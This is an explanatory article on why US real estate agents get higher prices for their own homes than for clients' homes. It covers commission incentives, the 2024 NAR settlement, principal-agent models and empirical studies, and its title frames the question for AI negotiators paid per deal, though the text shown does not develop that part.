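# Why real estate agents get more for their own homes than for their clients' homes, and what this predicts for AI delegates paid per deal

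## How agents are hired and paid to sell a home

Real estate agents in the United States sell homes for clients in return for a commission, a percentage of the sale price due when the sale closes. Several studies find that when agents sell their own homes, they get more than they do for clients' comparable homes, and some find that they also wait longer to sell. One explanation is that an agent selling for a client keeps roughly a cent and a half of each extra dollar of the price but bears much of the expense and effort of waiting for it. Rival explanations point to differences between agents' homes and clients' homes, or between agents and other owners. Most of the evidence comes from housing, but the same question applies to any intermediary who is paid only if a deal closes, including the operator of an AI system that negotiates for people on those terms.

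*Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve research note (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025), puts American home sales over the past decade at more than 5 million a year, worth about $1.5 trillion annually. Commissions and related costs came to about $170 billion in 2024, or 0.6 percent of the country's output.

### From listing to closing

A sale begins when the owner signs a listing agreement, a contract that hires an agent to market the home and sets the commission. The agent works under a brokerage firm, which takes part of the commission. Owners may negotiate the rate, but Ostrowski (2026) points out in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* that agents fill it in on the contract beforehand, and that an owner who has never sold a house may assume it is fixed.

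The seller and the agent then agree on an asking price, and the agent enters the home in the local Multiple Listing Service (MLS), a shared database that other agents search for their buyers. The seller's agent fills in the whole entry, which holds the address, the asking price, dozens of features and a short written description. Much of the research on agents' own homes draws on these records. The best-known study, *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005), used the MLS of Northern Illinois.

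The seller's agent then advertises the home, holds open houses and shows visitors around, and typically pays a substantial part of the marketing cost. The agent spends most of that time and money before receiving any commission, and doesn't recover all of it. In the Illinois records, owners withdrew about 22 percent of the homes from the market without a sale.

Suppose the owner has listed a house at $310,000 and a buyer offers $295,000 in the second week. The owner decides whether to accept, make a counter-offer or wait. But the owner may sell a house only a few times in a lifetime, while the agent follows the local market for a living and has a better idea of what the house is worth and what other buyers might bid. This gap in knowledge is the agent's information advantage. The agent's advice can change the owner's reservation price, which is the lowest offer the owner would take instead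 of waiting for another. An agent who calls $295,000 a strong offer for the season may be right, but the owner has no easy way to check.

Once the buyer and seller agree, they sign a contract. The buyer then arranges the money, and the house changes hands on the closing date. The commission comes out of the seller's proceeds at closing. Researchers compare agents' homes with clients' homes first on price and then on time on market, which is the number of days from listing to sale.

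### Who pays whom

A home sale usually involves two agents, one for each side, and the seller traditionally pays both. Levitt and Syverson describe the standard commission as 6 percent of the sale price, split evenly between the seller's agent and the buyer's agent, who each give roughly half of their share to their firm. On a $300,000 house, the commission is $18,000, each side receives $9,000, and each agent keeps about $4,500.

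| Who receives it | Share of price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent | 1.5% | $4,500 |
| Firm of the seller's agent | 1.5% | $4,500 |
| Buyer's agent | 1.5% | $4,500 |
| Firm of the buyer's agent | 1.5% | $4,500 |
| Owner, before other costs | 94% | $282,000 |

The firm usually takes half, but at RE/MAX, a large brokerage chain, agents pay the firm a fixed fee and keep the whole commission. If the buyer has no agent, the seller's side doesn't have to share the commission, so it receives twice as much.

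The practice of sellers paying the buyer's agent rested on a rule of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade association. The rule required the seller's agent to advertise in the MLS entry what the buyer's agent would receive. The industry called this "cooperative compensation" (Fortune, 2024). Buyers were not billed for it, though they may have paid some or all of it through a higher price for the house.

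Banerjee and Paciorek collected the advertised rates from tens of millions of listings between 1995 and 2023. The average offer to the buyer's agent fell from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent, and rising house prices could explain more than half of that decline. In 2002 the offers clustered tightly at 3 percent. By 2022 they had spread out between 2 and 3 percent. The most common offer nationally was still 3 percent, but about half of the listings in the New York area offered 2 percent. The MLS records do not show what the seller's own agent received, so the familiar total of 6 percent assumes an even split. Banerjee and Paciorek think such a split is likely in most cases but could not observe it.

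Sellers who offered buyers' agents a commission below the local norm risked losing more on the sale than they saved. A buyer's agent could see the rate on every listing and had a reason to steer clients away from the low ones. Banerjee and Paciorek cite earlier work by Barwick and Wong, who found that homes with low advertised commissions stayed on the market longer and were less likely to sell at all. Grochulski and Wang (2025), in *Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission*, offer a more formal account, in which brokers together run a trading platform, sign up nearly all the buyers, and so face sellers as a monopolist would.

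### The 2024 settlement and commissions since

Home sellers sued NAR and several large brokerages, arguing that the rule on advertised offers kept commissions high, and a jury awarded them $1.8 billion. In March 2024 NAR settled for $418 million and agreed to change its rules. It denies wrongdoing.

Under NAR rules in effect since August 17, 2024, nobody may offer compensation to the buyer's agent on an MLS (NAR, 2024). An agent who works with a buyer must also sign a written agreement with that buyer before they tour a home. The agreement must state the fee in definite terms, such as a flat sum, a percentage or an hourly rate, and the agent may not collect more than that from any source. Sellers no longer have to offer the buyer's agent anything, but they may still do so outside the MLS.

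These changes look permanent. The trial court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024, and a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit rejected every objection to it on August 19, 2026, in *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors*. In *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*, Williams (2026) says an appeal to the Supreme Court remains possible in theory, but he thinks the new rules are now unlikely to be overturned.

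Some economists had expected a large effect. Kim, whose 2025 model Banerjee and Paciorek discuss, calculated that separating the two sides' fees and leaving them to the market would cut commissions by at least half. So far, commissions have barely changed. Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* reports that the average buyer's agent received 2.36 percent in the third quarter of 2024, when the rules took effect, and 2.42 percent a year later. The earlier high in the same series was 2.51 percent at the start of 2023, according to Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025). Rates are higher for cheaper homes, at 2.52 percent below $500,000 and 2.22 percent at $1 million and above. Redfin is itself a brokerage, and its sample comes from its own agents' listings and from deals it refers to partners, so the level may not hold for the whole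 country. The lack of a large drop is harder to dismiss, because a survey by the company Clever, cited by Ostrowski, put the total commission for both sides at 5.49 percent in 2023 and 5.46 percent in 2026.

In a survey of 223 housing counselors described in RISMedia's *Five Terms Buyers Must Discuss With You Before Signing* (2026), only 7 percent said that their first-time buyers were paying lower commissions than a year before. In *The Economic Effects of the 2024 NAR Settlement*, the Rice University economists Duarte and Zhang (2025) combined administrative data with a large survey of agents. According to RISMedia (2025), they found no fall in commissions either, although more buyers were going without an agent.

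The state of the market probably explains part of this. When homes sell slowly, a buyer can ask the seller to cover the agent's fee and walk away if the seller refuses. An agent in Austin told Redfin that most buyers' agents there were asking for 3 percent, up from between 2.5 and 2.75 percent before the settlement. Written agreements may also do less to lower fees than reformers hoped. Banerjee and Paciorek looked at 15 states that had required them earlier, some since the 1990s, and found no measurable effect on the rates sellers advertised.

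Most of the old arrangement survives. The seller's agent still earns a percentage of the price, paid from the seller's proceeds when the sale closes, and only if it does. Sellers generally still pay the buyer's agent too, as Real Estate News (2025) reported from Redfin's data, but that payment is now negotiated instead of offered on the MLS. The total has fallen from 6 percent to about 5.5. The firm's half is the least certain part, because Levitt and Syverson's figure describes the early 2000s and firms may divide the money differently today. If the two sides still split the commission evenly, and each agent still splits evenly with the firm, the seller's agent keeps about 1.4 percent of the price instead of 1.5, which makes little difference to what follows.

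### Hiring someone who knows more

The owner's predicament is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal gives a task to someone else, the agent, who carries it out (in real estate, "agent" is also the job title). Trouble arises when the two want somewhat different things and the principal cannot tell whether the agent has done the job well. For example, a mechanic might recommend a new engine when a small part would do, or a travel agent might mention only the flights that pay the best commission.

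An agent selling a house can slack off by holding fewer open houses or writing a less detailed advertisement. The agent can also slant the advice, describing a middling offer as a good one to finish the sale sooner. Levitt and Syverson are mainly concerned with the advice. They argue that an owner may see the slant clearly and still do best to follow the recommendation, because the agent knows more and their interests overlap enough for the advice to be worth having.

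The problem disappears when the person doing the work also keeps the proceeds. A shopkeeper keeps whatever is left after paying rent and wages, and so gains in full from any extra revenue. Economists call such a person the residual claimant. In an ordinary home sale, the owner is close to being one, keeping 94 cents of each extra dollar at the traditional commission rate, but the agent who advises the owner keeps very little of it. An agent selling their own home is both adviser and owner.

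Real estate is unusually convenient for studying how fees affect advice, because agents regularly sell their own houses in the same suburbs and through the same MLS as their clients' houses. The Illinois records note when the agent has an ownership interest in the house, which was the case in 3,330 of the roughly 98,000 sales that Levitt and Syverson analyzed. Surgeons don't operate on themselves, so researchers in medicine have had to rely on indirect evidence. For example, Levitt and Syverson cite a finding by Gruber and Owings that doctors performed more caesarean sections where birth rates were falling. Underemployed doctors might have been creating work for themselves, but the finding has other possible explanations.

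### Comparing houses that are not alike

Agents do not live in average houses. In the Illinois sample their homes were larger and newer than other homes on the same block, with more fireplaces and master bathrooms, so a plain comparison of average prices would mix up the seller with the house. Researchers deal with this by regression, a statistical method that estimates how far the price moves with each recorded feature when the others stay the same. The features that the researcher includes for this purpose are called controls. Some capture size, such as bedrooms and garage spaces, and some capture quality, such as air conditioning or a brick exterior. Levitt and Syverson estimate that a fourth bedroom adds 6.1 percent to the price and central air conditioning 6.8 percent. If an agent's house has both and an otherwise similar client's house has neither, the bedroom and the cooling alone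 should make the agent's house about 13 percent dearer, and only a gap beyond that can count toward the seller's being an agent. Location needs a different treatment, because no list of features describes a neighborhood fully. Here the researchers give every city block its own constant, known as a fixed effect, which absorbs whatever the houses on that block share: the schools, the crime rate, the walk to the train. A further constant for each city in each year takes care of the general rise and fall of prices. In symbols,

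log(price) = β × (agent-owned) + γ × (features) + (city-and-year effect) + (block effect) + error,

where "agent-owned" equals 1 if the seller is an agent and 0 otherwise. Because the price enters as a logarithm, β is roughly the percentage by which agents' homes outsell comparable ones, the own-home premium.

A regression can control only for recorded features. Suppose that agents renovate their kitchens more often than other people do and that the MLS has no field for it. If buyers pay extra for the kitchen, the regression attributes the extra money to the agent's ownership, and β comes out too high even though the agent negotiated no differently. MLS records are incomplete and inconsistent enough for this to happen. Agents enter the data themselves, often omit the square footage, and in Illinois described air conditioning in more than fifty ways. Levitt and Syverson tried to reduce the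 problem by controlling for words in the written descriptions. "Granite" and "maple" went with higher prices, while "charming" went with no increase or with lower prices. They also dropped any house that sold twice within three years, since people who buy run-down houses to renovate and resell often hold an agent's license. These steps help, but they can't show that the problem is gone. Agents' homes had better recorded features, even compared with their neighbors' homes, so it would be a little surprising if their unrecorded features were only average.

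## What an extra dollar of price is worth to the agent

An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price earns $4,500 on a $300,000 house. If the house sells for $310,000, the agent earns $4,650. The additional $10,000 brings the agent $150 and the owner $9,400 after commissions. The agent's marginal share, the part of each additional dollar of price that the agent keeps, is 1.5 cents. The $4,500 fee is a good reason to get the house sold, but only the marginal share gives the agent a reason to hold out for a higher price, because the agent collects nearly all of the fee at any plausible price.

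The size of a fee doesn't determine the agent's marginal share, which is the part of each extra dollar of price that goes to the agent. The two are easy to confuse when the fee is a plain percentage, because the same rate applies to every dollar. On a $300,000 sale, a 1.5 percent commission comes to $4,500. A flat fee of $4,500 costs the owner the same, but its marginal share is zero. A fee of 22.5 percent of everything above $280,000 also comes to $4,500, but its marginal share is fifteen times that of the commission.

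The agent has to weigh this marginal share against the cost of waiting. Levitt and Syverson suppose that each week on the market costs the agent $200 in money and time. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price would need to be certain of an offer $13,333 higher next week to recover that $200. The owner of a $300,000 house would gladly wait a week for a gain of more than 4 percent. At the current share of about 1.4 percent, the agent would need nearly $14,300 more. Even at 3 percent, double the share Levitt and Syverson used, the agent would still need $6,667 more.

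Levitt and Syverson compare the agent's incentive with that of a sharecropper, who typically gives the landowner half the crop. Some economists think farmers who keep only 50 cents of each extra dollar farm the land less well than they otherwise would. A real estate agent keeps only a cent and a half of each extra dollar. Sharecroppers also tend to deal with the same landowner year after year, while an agent may never work for the same seller again.

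### Waiting for a better offer

Agents don't know what offers will come later, so they have to weigh each one against the chance of a better one. Economists call this a stopping problem, and a small example shows how the marginal share affects the decision. Suppose one offer arrives each week, every amount between $280,000 and $320,000 is equally likely, and an offer lapses if the seller doesn't take it. Whoever decides keeps a share *m* of the price and bears a cost *k* for each week. The best policy is to accept the first offer at or above a fixed reservation price *R*.

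To find *R*, compare an offer of exactly that amount with one more week of waiting. The next offer will be higher with probability (320,000 − R)/40,000, and the average improvement will then be (320,000 − R)/2. A lower offer costs nothing beyond the week, because the decision-maker turns it down and goes on waiting. Multiplying the chance by the improvement gives the expected gain in price, and at the reservation price the decision-maker's share of that gain just covers the week's cost:

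k = m × (320,000 − R)² / 80,000.

For an agent deciding on a client's behalf, *m* is 0.015 and *k* is $200. The squared term is then about 1.07 billion and its root 32,660, so the reservation price is about $287,300, and the agent would accept roughly four offers in five. An agent selling their own home does the same $200 worth of work each week and also pays, say, $300 in interest, taxes and upkeep, but keeps the whole price, apart from a few cents per dollar that usually go to a buyer's agent and barely change the answer. This agent would accept only about one offer in six.

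| | Agent deciding for a client | Agent selling own home |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal share | 1.5% | 100% |
| Weekly cost | $200 | $500 |
| Gain in price that justifies a week's wait | $13,333 | $500 |
| Reservation price | $287,300 | $313,700 |
| Average sale price | $303,700 | $316,800 |
| Average wait | 1.2 weeks | 6.3 weeks |

The agent's own house sells for about $13,200 (4.3 percent) more than a client's and takes five weeks longer to sell. The agent has the same skill and faces the same buyers in both cases. Both differences come from the third row, the weekly cost divided by the marginal share.

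An impatient agent's client loses far more than the agent saves. Suppose the client pays the $300 a week for the house and keeps 94 percent of the price. If the agent were as patient with the client's house as with their own, the client would be about $10,800 better off after paying for the extra weeks. The agent would earn $200 more in commission but have $1,020 more in costs, leaving them about $820 worse off. Both would gain if the client paid the agent $2,000 to be patient, but the client would have trouble telling a patient agent from an idle one.

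The example assumes that the client follows the agent's advice on every offer, and it leaves out the agent's reputation and the possibility that buyers grow suspicious of a house that has been on the market for months. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the spread of offers. If offers ranged only from $290,000 to $310,000, the agent would advise the client to take the first one, whatever it was, and the gap in average price would shrink to about $7,800. The house's running costs matter less. If the agent-owner's weekly cost rose from $500 to $1,000, the average price would still be about $315,500 and the wait four and a half weeks.

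A moderately higher commission would not close the gap either. Because the formula contains a square, the client has to quadruple the agent's share to halve the distance between the reservation price and the best possible offer. An agent who kept 3 percent would sell the house for $308,500 on average, and one who kept the entire 6 percent would sell it for $311,800. To make the agent as choosy with a client's house as with their own, the client would have to give up 40 percent of the price.

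*Real Estate Brokers and Commission* (Shy, 2009) presents a similar model in which the seller posts a price and one buyer at a time takes it or leaves it. When delay costs the agent and the seller the same, the agent prefers a lower price than the seller does whenever the agent's share is below 50 percent. Shy begins with a simpler case that has only two kinds of buyer. Suppose half of them will pay $20,000 more than the other half, and a single agent receives the whole 6 percent commission. The agent would rather take the low price at once if another period of waiting costs more than $1,200. The seller would agree only if it cost more than $18,800. Between those figures, the agent wants the quicker sale and the seller wants to hold out for the higher price.

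Shy then asks what commission a seller should choose if the agent's advice in effect sets the price. If buyers will pay between $225,000 and $275,000, and a month's delay costs the seller $1,000 and the agent $300, the best rate for the seller is 3.47 percent. At that rate the agent asks about $254,200, while a seller who set the price alone would, by Shy's formula, ask about $267,800. Even the best commission therefore leaves much of the conflict in place. The seller is right to tolerate it, because raising the rate by one point on a $300,000 house costs $3,000, most of it paid on the part of the price the agent would have obtained anyway.

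Shy concludes that a 6 percent commission is too high if one agent receives all of it but may be needed if several people share it. The best rates in his calibrations range from 1.64 to 6.54 percent, all above the 1.5 percent that an individual agent traditionally keeps. But his model leaves out the possibility that agents work harder for a higher commission, and he warns that he cannot tell whether including it would lengthen or shorten the waiting times.

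He also defends the agent's haste, at least from society's point of view. A low price moves money from the seller to the buyer, while a long wait uses up time and interest that nobody gets back. In the stopping example, the quick sale saves about $2,550 in weekly costs. The argument is weaker if buyers who offer more would also get more out of the house, because an early sale may then go to someone who would get less out of it. In either case, the owner hired the agent to get a good price and ends up with a lower one.

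### Flat fees and buyers' agents

Some agents charge a flat fee instead of a percentage. If the agent receives $4,500 at closing whatever the price, a better offer earns the agent nothing extra, while waiting for one still costs the agent $200 a week. In the stopping example, the agent therefore recommends the first offer, and the house sells for $300,000 on average. Under the usual percentage, the average price is about $3,700 higher. When the agent owns the house, it is $16,800 higher than under the flat fee, so the percentage achieves a little over a fifth of the possible gain.

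Zorn and Larsen (1986), in *The Incentive Effects of Flat‐Fee and Percentage Commissions for Real Estate Brokers*, found that under plausible assumptions flat fees and percentage commissions give the agent equivalent incentives, and that in general neither fully aligns the agent with the owner. Which one is preferable depends on the pricing strategy and the people involved. A flat fee due at closing shares the percentage's main fault, which is that the agent receives nothing until the house sells. Paying the flat fee in advance would remove the agent's reason to hurry, but also the incentive to find a buyer.

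A percentage commission is worse for buyers than for sellers, because the buyer wants a low price and the buyer's agent earns more from a high one. If the buyer pays $310,000 instead of $300,000, the buyer spends $10,000 more and the buyer's agent earns $150 more. Kryzanowski, Wu and Zhou (2021), in *Conflicts of Interest and Agent Heterogeneity in Buyer Brokerage*, point out that of the four people in a typical sale (two clients and two agents), only the buyer benefits from a low price. The agent's larger incentive to favor a higher bid is probably that it is more likely to succeed, since the agent gets paid only if some bid does. A flat fee would remove the $150 incentive but not the incentive to close a deal, so it would help buyers modestly and hurt sellers modestly.

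According to Kryzanowski and colleagues, the buyer's agent is restrained because a buyer who has signed nothing can leave. In their model, the agent suggests an offer, and the buyer has a private limit plus some tolerance for being talked above it. If the suggestion exceeds the limit by more than that tolerance, the buyer drops the agent, who earns nothing. The restraint is weakest for the most capable agents, because they guess the limits more accurately and buyers give them more latitude. In Quebec, buyers with such agents paid more relative to the asking price, which fits this pattern. The written agreements that American buyers must now sign may have weakened the restraint where they tie the buyer to a single agent.

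### Effort and price over the life of a listing

The stopping example assumes that offers arrive by themselves, but in practice the agent has to work for them, and the owner sees only some of that work. The first economists to apply principal-agent theory to real estate therefore studied effort as well as price, and found that the two interact. Zorn and Larsen compared the actual contract with the "first-best", the outcome if the agent wanted exactly what the owner wants. They found that an owner who employs an agent may do best to list the house below the first-best price, because checking on the agent's effort is expensive and giving up some of the price can bring the agent's interests closer to the owner's.

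The agent's incentives also depend on how soon the listing agreement expires. Geltner, Kluger and Miller (1991), in *Optimal Price and Selling Effort*, calculated that the agent does best by working less at first and more as the deadline approaches, which they call "rational procrastination". Near the end, the agent works about as hard as the owner would want. But the conflict over the reservation price grows over the same period and is most severe just before the agreement expires, when the agent is about to lose the whole fee. Shorter agreements make this price conflict worse.

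Something similar happens in the stopping example if the agent expects the owner to hire someone else when the listing runs out. In the final week, the agent would advise a client to take even the lowest offer, $280,000, because the alternative is no commission. The client can relist the house, so they have no reason to accept less than they would have the week before. An owner who signs a short agreement to motivate the agent will probably get more effort, but has more reason to be suspicious of the agent's advice in the last few days.

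Arnold (1992), in *The Principal‐Agent Relationship in Real Estate Brokerage Services*, was more favorable to the percentage. He compared it with a flat fee and with consignment, in which the owner names a sum and the agent keeps whatever the house brings above it. Only the percentage could achieve the first-best in his model, and whether it did depended on how patient each side was and on what the house cost to own while it was for sale. The stopping example shows how this is possible, because owner and agent want the same reservation price when their weekly costs are in the same proportion as their shares. If the owner keeps 94 percent and pays $300 a week, the weekly cost to an agent with 1.5 percent would have to be a little under $5. The percentage can therefore be right in principle, but it is far from right if the agent's cost is anything like $200 a week. A flat fee can't align the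 two at any weekly cost. Consignment makes the agent in the example too patient, because the agent keeps every extra dollar of price while the owner pays the interest. The agent holds out for $316,000 and takes ten weeks on average.

Competition between agents may make up for some of the missing effort. Any agent in the MLS can bring the buyer, and only the one who does gets the buyer's side of the commission. Fisher and Yavas, in *Real Estate Brokerage*, model this as a race in which a percentage commission can produce the best level of effort even though each agent would receive only part of the benefit. But a race gives agents a reason to be quick, and doesn't give the seller's own agent a reason to advise waiting.

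### Why the percentage has lasted

If the marginal share is so small, owners and agents should be able to find a contract that suits them both better. Anglin and Arnott (1991), in *Residential Real Estate Brokerage as a Principal-Agent Problem*, used the standard theory to predict the features of such a contract and found many of them missing from actual contracts. They judged that the commission contract allocates risk badly, motivates agents poorly and favors established agents over new ones. They suspected that the theory neglects the practical need for a contract that people can understand and that works tolerably well even when its assumptions are wrong.

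The most natural fix is a commission rate that rises with the price. The owner would pay little or nothing on the part of the price that any competent agent could get, and a large share of the rest. A fee of 22.5 percent of the price above $280,000 would raise the average price in the stopping example to about $315,800, nearly what the agent-owner gets. Levitt and Syverson see no obvious reason, other than simplicity, to pay a commission on prices far below what a house is certainly worth. But someone has to choose the $280,000 threshold, and the owner hired an agent partly because they don't know what the house is worth. If offers turn out to range from $260,000 to $300,000, the agent can earn at most $4,500 and may refuse the listing. If they range from $300,000 to $340,000, the agent earns $9,000 just for getting an ordinary offer of $320,000. Worse, the owner would normally get the estimate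 of the house's value from the agent, who would now profit from making it too low.

*Optimal Contract Design in Residential Brokerage* (Liu and Xie, 2019) studies how a seller can get an agent both to gather information and to report it honestly. A single fixed commission rate is best if the agent has no special information or has it from the start. If the agent has to gather it, the best rate varies with what the agent reports, but even this contract distorts decisions about how to market the house. The result makes the ordinary fixed percentage easier to defend than the agent's share of an extra dollar would suggest, though the agent still prefers a quick sale.

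The agent could also buy the house outright and resell it, as a used-car dealer does. The agent would then keep every extra dollar of the resale price, but Levitt and Syverson think the expense rules this out. Interest on a $200,000 house is $1,000 to $1,500 a month, so a dealer who took three to six months to resell it would pay $3,000 to $9,000, which could well exceed what owners now lose. The house would also stand empty in the meantime, and the dealer, who is better informed than the owner, would be bargaining against the owner to buy it cheaply. These explanations are reasonable, but Anglin and Arnott had earlier made the same comparison with cars and found no compelling reason why so few people deal in used houses. The two trades are also less different than they look, because some car lots sell on consignment for the owner, usually at the cheap end of the market.

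*An Optimal Incentive System for Real Estate Agents* (Jares, Larsen and Zorn, 2000) proposes a plan meant to keep the dealer's incentives with less of the risk. The agent buys the house and receives a put option, the right to sell it back to the original owner. If the purchase price and the sell-back price are both $300,000 and the agent finds a buyer at $316,000, the agent keeps the $16,000. If no good buyer appears, the agent returns the house. The agent has a strong reason to hold out for more, and the owner has a reason to help, since the house may come back. But the two still have to agree on the $300,000, and the agent's information advantage is just as useful in that negotiation.

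The blog post *Real Real Estate Agents* notes that this plan changes nothing for the buyer's agent, and suggests that the owner instead sell the listing agent a 20 percent stake in the house. In the stopping example, an agent who bought the stake and paid a fifth of the running costs would get about $314,900 for the house, achieving most of the available gain. But the stake would tie up $60,000 of the agent's money in every $300,000 listing, or $600,000 across ten listings.

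If the owner paid the agent's weekly costs directly, there would be no need to value the house, and the agent would have no reason to hurry. But the owner would have to know whether the agent had spent the week on this house or on another. Wang and Yang (2017), in *Will a Fixed-Rate Commission Contract Continue to Prevail?*, attribute the dominance of the fixed percentage to this difficulty of monitoring effort and to the multiple listing service (MLS).

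An owner can also keep the percentage commission and get a second opinion from an independent appraiser, who charges little and has no stake in whether the house sells this week. Levitt and Syverson find it surprising that sellers don't hire appraisers more often. Appraisers may know less than local agents about prices on a particular street, and they may not try very hard to find out because their pay doesn't depend on the answer. An appraisal also estimates the value on one day, while the owner has to decide whether a better buyer is likely to come next month. Owners may also accept slanted advice in return for having someone advertise the house, show it and see the sale through to closing.

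## How much more agents get for their own homes

If agents nudge their clients toward quick sales, agents' own homes should sell for more and take longer to sell. Levitt and Syverson tested both predictions on 98,038 sales of single-family houses in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002. They chose the largest suburbs where most listings were detached houses and few sales were new construction. The agent owned the house in 3.4 percent of the sales.

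Agents' houses sold for about $57,600 more than other houses in the same suburb and year, in a sample where the average price was $271,400. They also took 24 days longer to sell, against an average of 94 days. Comparing only houses on the same block narrows these raw gaps to $48,400 and 15 days. But agents own bigger and newer houses than their neighbors, so Levitt and Syverson added controls in stages to see how much of the gaps would remain.

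| What the comparison holds equal | Price gap | Extra days on market |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb, year and size of house | 4.8% | 16.9 |
| Also recorded quality and the listing agent's sales volume | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| Also the wording of the description | 3.8% | 10.3 |
| Also the city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |
| Also the individual agent | 2.9% | 6.5 |

### What each control removes

The first row rules out the simplest explanation, that agents own larger houses than other people. Size accounts for almost two-thirds of the differences in price between houses in the same suburb and year.

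The second row adds the recorded signs of quality. It also adds the number of sales the listing agent made, because an experienced agent might get a better price for anybody. Agents selling their own houses had made roughly 40 percent fewer sales than the agents who listed other houses on the same block, so the premium doesn't come from a few busy, successful agents who happen to sell their own homes.

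The listings' descriptions suggest that agents did tend to have better kitchens. The word "granite" appeared in only 2 percent of all listings, but it was 3.3 percentage points more common in agents' listings than in others on the same block, and houses whose listings mentioned it sold for about 9 percent more. Even so, controlling for dozens of such words lowered the price gap only from 4.2 to 3.8 percent. Levitt and Syverson also dropped all 15,232 houses whose descriptions suggested disrepair, with phrases like "as-is" or "handyman special", in case clients' run-down houses were creating the gap. In the fullest comparison by block, agents' homes still sold for 3.6 percent more and took 9.2 days longer to sell.

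Adding the block effects hardly changes the estimates, which suggests that the earlier controls already captured most of what matters about location. Levitt and Syverson kept these estimates, a 3.7 percent higher price and 9.5 more days on the market, as their main result when they published the paper in 2008. With the margins of error, the price difference ranges from about 3.1 to 4.3 percent and the extra wait from 5 to 14 days.

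On a house at the median price of $208,000, a premium of 3.7 percent is worth about $7,700. The agent has to wait for that money, but the delay is short. Even after subtracting interest for the delay at 20 percent a year, a rate they consider extremely high, Levitt and Syverson found a premium of 3.2 percent, or about $6,700.

### The same agent, two kinds of house

The last row of the table, from a footnote in Levitt and Syverson, may be the most useful. It compares the price an agent gets for their own home with the prices the same agent gets for clients, so lasting differences between agents in skill, diligence or local contacts don't affect the result. The premium falls to 2.9 percent, about $6,000 on the median house, and the extra wait falls to 6.5 days.

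The 2.9 percent figure is probably a better starting point than 3.7 percent for an owner who wants to know whether an agent would do better with the agent's own house. Neither figure rules out unrecorded differences between the houses, such as a beautiful garden at an agent's own home.

Levitt and Syverson tried to estimate how much such hidden differences could matter. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the share of price variation explained by the controls rose from 88.6 to 95.8 percent, and the premium fell by half a percentage point. If the remaining 4.2 percent had the same relation to agent ownership, controlling for it would lower the premium by another 0.3 points, to 3.4 percent. The same calculation for the wait gives 5.7 days. These results are reassuring if the hidden features resemble the recorded ones. If agents differ from other owners mainly in things that databases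 miss, the true premium could be lower.

The estimate of the extra wait is less certain than that of the premium. From the first row of the table to the last, the price gap shrinks by 40 percent and the time gap by more than 60 percent. Even with the block effects, the controls explain only 38 percent of the variation in time on market, leaving much more unexplained than for price.

The wait is also short compared with the stopping example, in which an agent-owner gained 4.3 percent by waiting five weeks longer. Agents in Chicago gained nearly as much while waiting only a week and a half longer. The example's offers and costs were invented, so it doesn't show how long the Chicago agents should have waited. But the comparison allows for other sources of the premium, such as harder bargaining or a better house.

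### Houses that did not sell

All of these estimates come from completed sales, so they may overstate how well a seller does by holding out for a higher price. Suppose two owners each have ten similar houses for sale. One accepts reasonable offers and sells all ten for $300,000 each. The other sells nine for $310,000 each and takes the tenth off the market after six months. The second owner's average sale price is $10,000 higher, but that average leaves out the unsold house, which has only cost the owner money.

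Levitt and Syverson report that agents in Illinois who put their own homes up for sale were slightly less likely to sell them than other owners were. For each group, they also added up the days that all the houses spent on the market, including those that never sold, and divided the total by the number of sales. The result was 135 days per sale for agents' houses and 111 for other houses. This 22 percent difference is about twice the one in the main comparison, but they did not adjust these totals for differences between the houses.

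Levitt and Syverson also estimated the chance of a sale directly, using a method that accounts for withdrawn listings, and again found that agents' own houses could be expected to take longer to sell. They also found that agents set higher asking prices on these houses. This fits the idea that agents hold out for more when the house is their own, and it means part of the difference is there before any buyer makes an offer.

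The difference in failed listings was larger in central Virginia. *Client Externality Effects of Agents Selling Their Own Properties* (Bian, Turnbull and Waller, 2017) reports that agents sold 341 of the 583 homes they listed for themselves, or 58 percent, and 67 percent of the client homes they were marketing at the same time. A client who wants an agent to be as patient as an agent-owner should therefore expect a somewhat greater risk of not selling, though a withdrawn house isn't necessarily a loss, since the owner can rent it out or try again the next spring.

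### Houses and condominiums in Texas

Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005) found a similar premium in Texas at about the same time, in *Conflicts between principals and agents*. They studied more than 300,000 listings of single-family houses from 1998 to 2002, about 193,000 of which ended in a sale. Agents owned about 3.2 percent of the listed houses, nearly the same proportion as in Illinois. The agents' houses sold for about 4.5 percent more than comparable client houses, and some estimates were as high as 7 percent.

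But agents in Texas did not wait significantly longer. Their houses sold about as fast as clients' houses when Rutherford and colleagues estimated the chance that a house still on the market would sell on a given day. They used this measure because more than a third of the listings were unsold and so had no sale date. It counts a house withdrawn after 90 days as 90 days without a sale instead of dropping it from the data.

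Agents could treat their own houses differently from their clients' and still wait just as long for a sale. Rutherford and colleagues point out that agents selling their own houses work harder to find buyers, which shortens the wait, but also ask for a higher price, which lengthens it by making each buyer less likely to accept. The wait can therefore be longer, shorter or the same. Levitt and Syverson's simpler prediction of a longer wait holds only if the higher price lengthens the wait more than the extra effort shortens it.

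*Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, 2007), by the same researchers, looked at condominiums in the same part of Texas. Agents again got more for their own property, and the premium of 3 to 7 percent was similar to the one for houses. Unlike in the study of houses, the agents' own homes stayed on the market longer.

Rutherford and colleagues had a sample of 21,051 condominium listings, about 9,500 of which did not sell. Comparing prices only for the units that sold could easily mislead, so they used a two-step correction. The method is standard in labor economics, where researchers know the age and education of people without jobs but not what those people would earn. The first step estimates how likely each condominium was to sell, given its features. The second uses that estimate to adjust the price comparison for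 the unsold units.

Condominiums are a useful check because they are more alike than houses. Two flats in the same building may differ only in their floor and their kitchen, so there is less room for the hidden differences that could inflate the premium for houses. If those differences produced most of the premium, it should have been much smaller for condominiums, and it wasn't. But an explanation based on the agent's information advantage also seems to predict a smaller premium, because a condominium owner can see what the flat downstairs sold for. Levitt and Syverson did find a smaller premium on blocks where the houses were alike. The condominium result therefore doesn't quite fit either explanation. The records also don't show whether the agents had bought their units to live in or as investments.

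### Do agents really wait longer?

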